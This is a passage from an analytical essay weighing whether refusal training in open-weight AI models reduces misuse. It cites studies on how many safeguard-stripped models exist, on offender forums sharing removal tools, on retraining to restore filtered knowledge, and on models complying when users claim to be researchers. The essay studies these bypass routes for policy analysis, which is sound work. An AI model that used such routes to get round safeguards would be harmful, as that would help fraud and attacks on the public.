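Counts of stripped models vary with the definition. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may be models for interactive fiction. Lin and colleagues included models that nobody had trained to refuse. Garcia and colleagues separated originals from copies and found 3,471 stripped models and 8,164 compressed versions of them, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used an AI model to sort the results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

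The evidence points to rapid growth in stripped models, which is the packaging stage described earlier. Michigan Public reported that the main site listed over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month before the easier tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

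Copying also makes the bypass hard to undo. Most producers publish a single stripped model, but other people then compress it to run on ordinary computers and post it under their own accounts and on other sites. Removing the first copy leaves the rest in place. Garcia and colleagues point out that three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed versions. Pressure on a few accounts could therefore make stripped models harder to find, though it could not recall the copies people already have. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the main site, but copies of its models remain elsewhere.

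Apps give people who could not run a model themselves access to one without safeguards. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI websites listed in public directories and found that 52 used models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Garcia and colleagues found 110 projects that mentioned the messaging app Telegram, where a user needs only to send a message. Of all 1,643 projects, they classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous ones were general chatbots, and some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as security researchers who study attacks and police who may want to simulate them.

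On spread, refusal training resembles the Kia thefts before the software upgrade, but with no comparable fix available.

### What offenders use

Evidence on which models offenders use is patchy. If they mostly use stripped models, refusal training is not stopping them, but stripping may matter less than it appears to if most use original or closed models.

The evidence is clearest for images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making artificial sexual images of children. For this crime, at least, altering downloaded models is central to how offenders work.

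For text, an early study found that criminal services used both open-weight and closed models. *Malla* (2024) identified eight language models behind these services and classed four as uncensored. Two of the four were open-weight, and the other two were older closed models from OpenAI, which were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Open-weight models have improved greatly in the several generations since.

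More recently, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Michigan Public describes a similar exchange on a cybercrime forum, where one user asked how to get round a model's safeguards for scam calls and another recommended a tool that removes safeguards.

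These cases show that some offenders want models with their safeguards removed, but not what share of crime involves such models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, involving at least 11 tools. Many of these could have involved only unmodified chatbots. Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely identify the model or describe how its defences performed.

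Published cases probably also overstate the role of closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how customers use their models and have issued reports on misuse. But no company has a record of what someone does at home with a model stripped of its safeguards, and investigators may learn about it only if they seize the computer.

### Less harm per act

A pack limit can save someone who takes every tablet in the house, because there are fewer to take. Refusal training could work similarly if people who cannot get full help settle for something less useful.

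The fraud tests give this some support. Ordinary models produced far less ready-made material than stripped ones, even when the questions sounded innocent. Someone who makes do with an ordinary model's general advice has to write more of the scam themselves, and may do it badly or lose interest.

People who switch to a stripped model may also get weaker help than they wanted. The most common size among the altered models in Sokhansanj's survey was about eight billion weights, or parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 350 times as many. The public can use K3's successor through Moonshot's apps, but running a stripped copy requires expensive servers. A person with only a laptop therefore has to choose between a very capable model that may refuse and a much less capable one that won't. In the terms used for displacement, *r* is below 1 for tasks that need the stronger model.

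That advantage depends on nobody offering the stronger stripped models as a service. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. But Garcia and colleagues describe a company that sells access to several such models, including one at 20 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The advantage also shrinks as small models improve, and they are already good enough to write a phishing email or a fake dating profile.

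Removing refusal training might itself make a model less capable, though the loss seems modest. In Sokhansanj's tests, about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the ordinary models. Errors at that rate would inconvenience a fraudster but not stop one.

### Taking out the knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches the model to refuse requests for it. Keeping that knowledge out of the model is closer to detoxifying household gas, because removing the refusals would then not expose it.

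In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. For a milder filter, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. They then trained separate 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

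The test used questions about specialised but harmless biology as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder form, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer noticeably.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models were still resistant after 10,000.

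O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone who can manage a hundred can probably manage thousands. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. They expect finding suitable text to be harder, since the material for their test cost its makers over $200,000 to produce. Filtering therefore raises *F* greatly, from minutes of work to perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. But one person who did this could share the restored model with everyone, which had no equivalent in the case of household gas.

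Filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, and did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web might find such passages itself, although the researchers note that its user could have searched too. Adding another defence helped against this, but no combination they tested withstood both further training and supplied text. The models were small, answered only multiple-choice questions and were not competitive with others of their size, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

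Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A model needs no rare facts to encourage a violent person or write a cruel message. They also cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both rely on much the same knowledge.

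Moonshot attempted something like that separation. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut hacking material from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which roughly doubled its failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The release therefore made much stronger hacking help available to the public, though not as strong as it would have been without the cut.

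Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the figures come from a launch announcement, not a technical report. Maier also says the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cut limited what Moonshot added but did not remove what the base had already learned, so it was a much milder measure than training from scratch on filtered text. The score doesn't show how easily someone could train the lost skill back in.

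Filtering and refusals thus help stop different people. A patient, skilled actor who wants rare scientific knowledge can easily remove a refusal, but may struggle to replace what a model never learned. A refusal might stop an impulsive person who wants encouragement or a quick script, but filtering won't, because neither requires rare knowledge.

### Whether a model can judge misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection that would apply even if nobody could remove a model's safeguards. They argue that safety, with a few exceptions, depends on how people use a model and cannot be a property of the model itself. A phishing email and an honest one may both include a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To prevent phishing for certain, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor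 would put the main defences where the harm occurs, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

The tests above largely support them. In the UK AISI study, models refused almost every question about identity theft when the user admitted a criminal purpose, but helped much more when the same questions appeared to come from a security researcher. The models relied on what the user chose to say because they had no way to check it.

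But a barrier can reduce harm without recognising bad intentions. A shop assistant who applies the pack limit does not know which customer is in danger, and a speed hump slows careful drivers too. Such a rule is justified if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the trouble it causes everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning in one case. A model cannot determine whether the subject of a nude image consented, but they think refusing to make any such images is a worthwhile trade-off, though refusing to write any emails would obviously not be. They also say that refusal training has some use but cannot be the main defence against misuse.

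The reply works best where people have few innocent reasons to ask, or where casual users won't bother to make up even a thin excuse. It doesn't defend refusals where users have a strong motive and can easily give a plausible excuse, as in most fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest exception is sexual imagery of children, which is harmful however it is used, so a model needs no context to determine that it should refuse. Yet the clearest evidence of offenders using modified open-weight models also involves this crime, which shows that even a rule a model can apply without context can be easy for users to remove.

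## Many small harms or a few large ones: a worked calculation

Refusal training is most likely to stop casual actors, so its value depends on how much of the total harm they would cause. For each group of actors, the harm that a barrier prevents is:

*N* × *h* × *d* × (1 − *s* × *r*)

*N* is the number of acts people would carry out without the barrier, and *h* is still the harm of each act. *d*, which earlier meant the added effort, is now the share of acts the barrier stops. The last factor adjusts for substitution as before, where *s* (previously *q*) is the share of people who switch and *r* is the relative harm of what they switch to. Adding up the groups gives the total.

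Bypass lowers *d*, because the barrier has not stopped someone who gets past it. Substitution counts towards *s*.

### Three invented cases

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Small harms | Rare disasters | Ready-made bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual acts | 1,000, harm 1 each | 1,000, harm 1 each | 1,000, harm 1 each |
| Share of casual acts stopped | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Skilled acts | 10, harm 10 each | 10, harm 1,000 each | 10, harm 10 each |
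| Total harm without the barrier | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Harm prevented, casual actors | 360 | 360 | 60 |
| Harm prevented, skilled actors | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Share of all harm prevented | 33% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

*In every case, half of the casual actors whom the barrier stops switch to something 80% as harmful. The barrier stops 5% of skilled acts, and 90% of those actors switch to something equally harmful.*

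In the small-harms case, the barrier stops 600 casual acts. Substitution brings back 240 units of harm, which leaves 360 prevented. Skilled actors hardly affect the result because they cause only 100 of the 1,100 units.

The rare-disasters case changes only the harm of each skilled act. The barrier now prevents 410 units of harm instead of 360.5, but that is less than 4% of the total. Even if it stopped every casual actor and none found a substitute, it would prevent less than 10% of the harm.

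The ready-made-bypass case again involves small harms, but most casual actors can now easily get a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. The barrier loses five sixths of its effect, although nobody has become more skilled or determined.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model of the same kind for AI assistants that run on a company's servers. It starts from how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt and how their chance of success grows with that time. Safeguards add to the time needed. For example, if a project takes 20 days with an unrestricted assistant and getting past the safeguards takes another 30, someone prepared to spend 40 days will not finish.

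They also simulated what happens when a trick that defeats the safeguards on every request suddenly appears. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because attempts take time. That would give the developer time to fix the weakness or restrict access, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once people have downloaded it.

### Where the harm is concentrated

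Suicide and car theft resemble the small-harms case. A suicide usually kills one person and a theft usually takes one car, so the total harm depends mainly on how many people act. Skilled actors can each be several times as dangerous as unskilled ones and still account for a minority of the harm.

Mass-casualty attacks are more like the rare-disasters case. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. The curve they fitted to attacks with at least ten deaths implies that the worst tenth of those attacks caused about half of the deaths. Other curves fit the data about as well, so that share is approximate.

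Fraud could count as many small harms or a few large ones. Each victim may lose only a little, but one organised group can cheat thousands of people. If a few groups cause most of the losses, stopping amateurs will not reduce the total much.

### A small share of a very large harm

Preventing 4% of an enormous harm can still be worthwhile if the barrier costs little. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) make a similar argument in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* about AI that can predict toxic chemicals. They think having fewer people capable of causing harm is still desirable, even though some malicious people could get round restrictions by training their own models. The restrictions they favour would keep such a model on its owner's servers, which is a much stronger barrier than refusal training on a downloaded copy.

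A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits legitimate users lose. Suppose that in the rare-disasters case the model's benefits are worth ten times the harm it does. Refusals would then be worth having as long as they deprived legitimate users of less than about 0.4% of those benefits.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates a 0.15% chance each year that one person, or a very small group, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards, the estimated chance would rise to 1.0% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

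Suppose refusal training prevented 0.5% of those 12,000 additional deaths, the same share as for skilled actors in the invented cases. It would save 60 lives a year, close to the 70 or so in the most favourable estimate for the British pack limit. But the plausible range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and nobody has measured the 0.5%. The true share could be zero, and researchers could not distinguish that from 0.5% by studying real attacks.

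Another reply is that some would-be attackers are unskilled, so a weak barrier might stop more than 5% of them. Righetti's model gives this some support. In the model, AI coaching would raise the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a virus from 20% to 40%. Among people with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, a far larger group, the share would rise from 1% to 11%. Most of the people AI makes dangerous would therefore not be experts.

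Laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a randomized trial of AI help with laboratory work. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

### Lone attackers

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of people who have pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, concludes that such people generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. The evidence is patchy because the database doesn't record the education of 393 of its 541 people. Of the other 148 people, 54 had some postgraduate education, though news reports may be more likely to mention a doctorate than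 the lack of one.

Unskilled people can still commit deadly attacks. Twelve individuals in the database each carried out a plot that killed at least five people, and together they killed 203. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and all 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. That toll is terrible but far below the scale of an epidemic. Binder found that sophisticated biological plots were extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access.

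START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* compared lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations, using 458 plots and attacks from 1990 to 2011. The lone actors and cells used less sophisticated weapons, but 51% of their plots led to an attack, compared with 42% for the organisations. Simple plans may be easier to carry out. A lone person's abandoned plan may also be less likely to be noticed, which would make the 51% too high.

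Getting past refusal training, however, takes no knowledge of chemistry or biology, because an attacker can download a model with its refusals already removed. Whether refusal training stops an unskilled attacker therefore depends on whether they would take the trouble to do this.

Most people planning a large attack would probably take the 20 minutes to download a model with its safeguards removed. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone-actor terrorists in Europe and North America. Few were highly capable, and only 15% had a military or paramilitary background. But only 11% decided to attack spontaneously, and their preparations generally began months or even years beforehand. The download would add almost nothing to that time. The sample probably exaggerates how much lone attackers plan, because the researchers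 mostly chose cases with plenty of information about the planning.

The same study partly supports the opposite view. Only 26% of the attackers took steps to keep their plot secret, and some left bomb-making manuals in plain sight. Someone that careless might ask the most popular chatbot and never look for a model with its safeguards removed. Refusals could then help, especially where a company monitors use. But Schuurman and colleagues point out that the few who were careful were among the most dangerous.

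Some of the people it does stop will choose another weapon, much as some terrorist groups turned to other attacks after airports began screening passengers. Binder reports that of 32 abandoned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. That would put *s* at 0.375 or higher.

The value of *r* depends on what the person was planning. A bomb may do as much harm as a crude poisoning, or more. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer not to push plotters towards conventional weapons. For someone who wanted to start an epidemic, *r* is close to zero, because no conventional attack by one person would kill nearly as many people. The rare-disasters case is therefore somewhat too pessimistic. With *r* at zero for skilled actors, the barrier would prevent 7.8% of the harm instead of 3.7%. The share is still small because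 the barrier stops so few skilled actors.

### When a weak barrier could do net harm

The calculation so far assumes that the developer would release the model with or without refusal training. If a developer or regulator allows the release because of the refusal training, that training is a partial cause of all the harm it fails to prevent.

Let *p* be the share of a model's potential harm that its refusals prevent, and *x* the chance that the developer would have held the model back without them. If the release would have happened anyway, the refusals reduce harm by *p*. If they tipped the decision, they add 1 − *p*. On average, their net benefit is:

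(1 − *x*) × *p* − *x* × (1 − *p*) = *p* − *x*

The refusals therefore do net harm whenever *x* is greater than *p*. For that to happen, they would need at least a one-in-three chance of tipping the decision in the small-harms case, but only a 4% chance in the rare-disasters case. So a weak barrier is most likely to backfire where the worst harm comes from people it can't stop.

This formula counts only misuse and leaves out the model's benefits. It also assumes that withholding the model would keep its abilities from people who would misuse them. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, withholding this one would prevent little misuse.

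The objection also applies only if a developer or regulator would have decided against release without refusal training. Some developers evidently do not need refusals to justify a release, since GLM-5.2 was released even though it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in SaferAI's test. For them, *x* is probably close to zero. It could be much higher for a cautious company that has promised not to release a dangerous model without safeguards and counts refusal training as one.

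A weak barrier could also take the place of a stronger one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if the most advanced models also had to be closed and protected against attempts to evade their safeguards, and synthetic DNA companies had to screen customers and orders.

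On these figures, the stronger measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. In the rare-disasters case, where refusal training removes only 3.7%, it would do net harm if it had more than about a 4% chance of replacing those measures. The forecasts are unreliable, however. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

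Not all of the measures compete with refusal training, either. A DNA company can screen orders regardless of what an AI model refuses, so refusals would displace screening only if politicians treated them as a reason not to require screening. Closed weights do compete, because a developer cannot both keep a model closed and publish it with removable safeguards.

### Risk compensation

Critics of safety measures have long argued that protection makes people careless, which researchers call risk compensation. In its strong form, people have a level of risk they are comfortable with, and when a safety measure lowers it, they behave more dangerously until they are back at that level. A weaker version is that carelessness cancels only part of the benefit.

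In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) looked at reviews of several measures that people often say lead users to take more risks. They found no good evidence that helmets made cyclists or skiers more reckless, or that circumcision or drugs to prevent HIV led to riskier sex. People vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, were less likely to have unprotected sex than unvaccinated people.

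In six randomized trials of face masks, people who received masks did not wash their hands less. But none of these trials was designed to measure risk compensation, and in some, people also received soap.

Mantzari and colleagues want to abandon the idea of risk compensation entirely, which goes further than their evidence. In two trials of HIV-prevention drugs, the rate ratio for bacterial sexually transmitted infections was 1.14, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.34, so an increase of up to about a third remains possible. They also accept that the question is unsettled for driving. Their evidence better supports their narrower conclusion that risk compensation is unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a protective measure across a population.

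Most of this research is about people who change their own behaviour because they feel protected. With AI, the worry is that refusals will reassure developers and regulators, who control what everyone else can get. Child-resistant medicine caps are a closer comparison, because the cap is meant to stop a child from opening the bottle, but a parent decides where to leave it.

The United States began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin in 1972. A 1984 economic analysis found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and a rise in poisonings from painkillers generally. It attributed these results to parents, who may have left the awkward caps off or trusted "child-proof" bottles too much.

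Broader figures make a large effect of this kind look unlikely. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, emergency visits by children under five who had swallowed products covered by the packaging rules fell from 2.9 per 1,000 in 1974 to 2.0 in 1981. For products the rules did not cover, the rate rose only from 3.2 to 3.3. That rate should have risen more if parents had become much more careless in general. They may still have become careless with particular products, such as painkillers without the new caps.

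The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) estimates that child-resistant caps may have saved about 700 children. The commission is responsible for the packaging rules, so it is not a neutral judge, but the fall in emergency visits also suggests that the caps worked.

Institutions can also overrate a safeguard, as the early promotion of locked pesticide storage showed. A company deciding whether to release a model has more reason to do this than a parent does, because it may gain customers and prestige from the release while other people suffer most of the harm.
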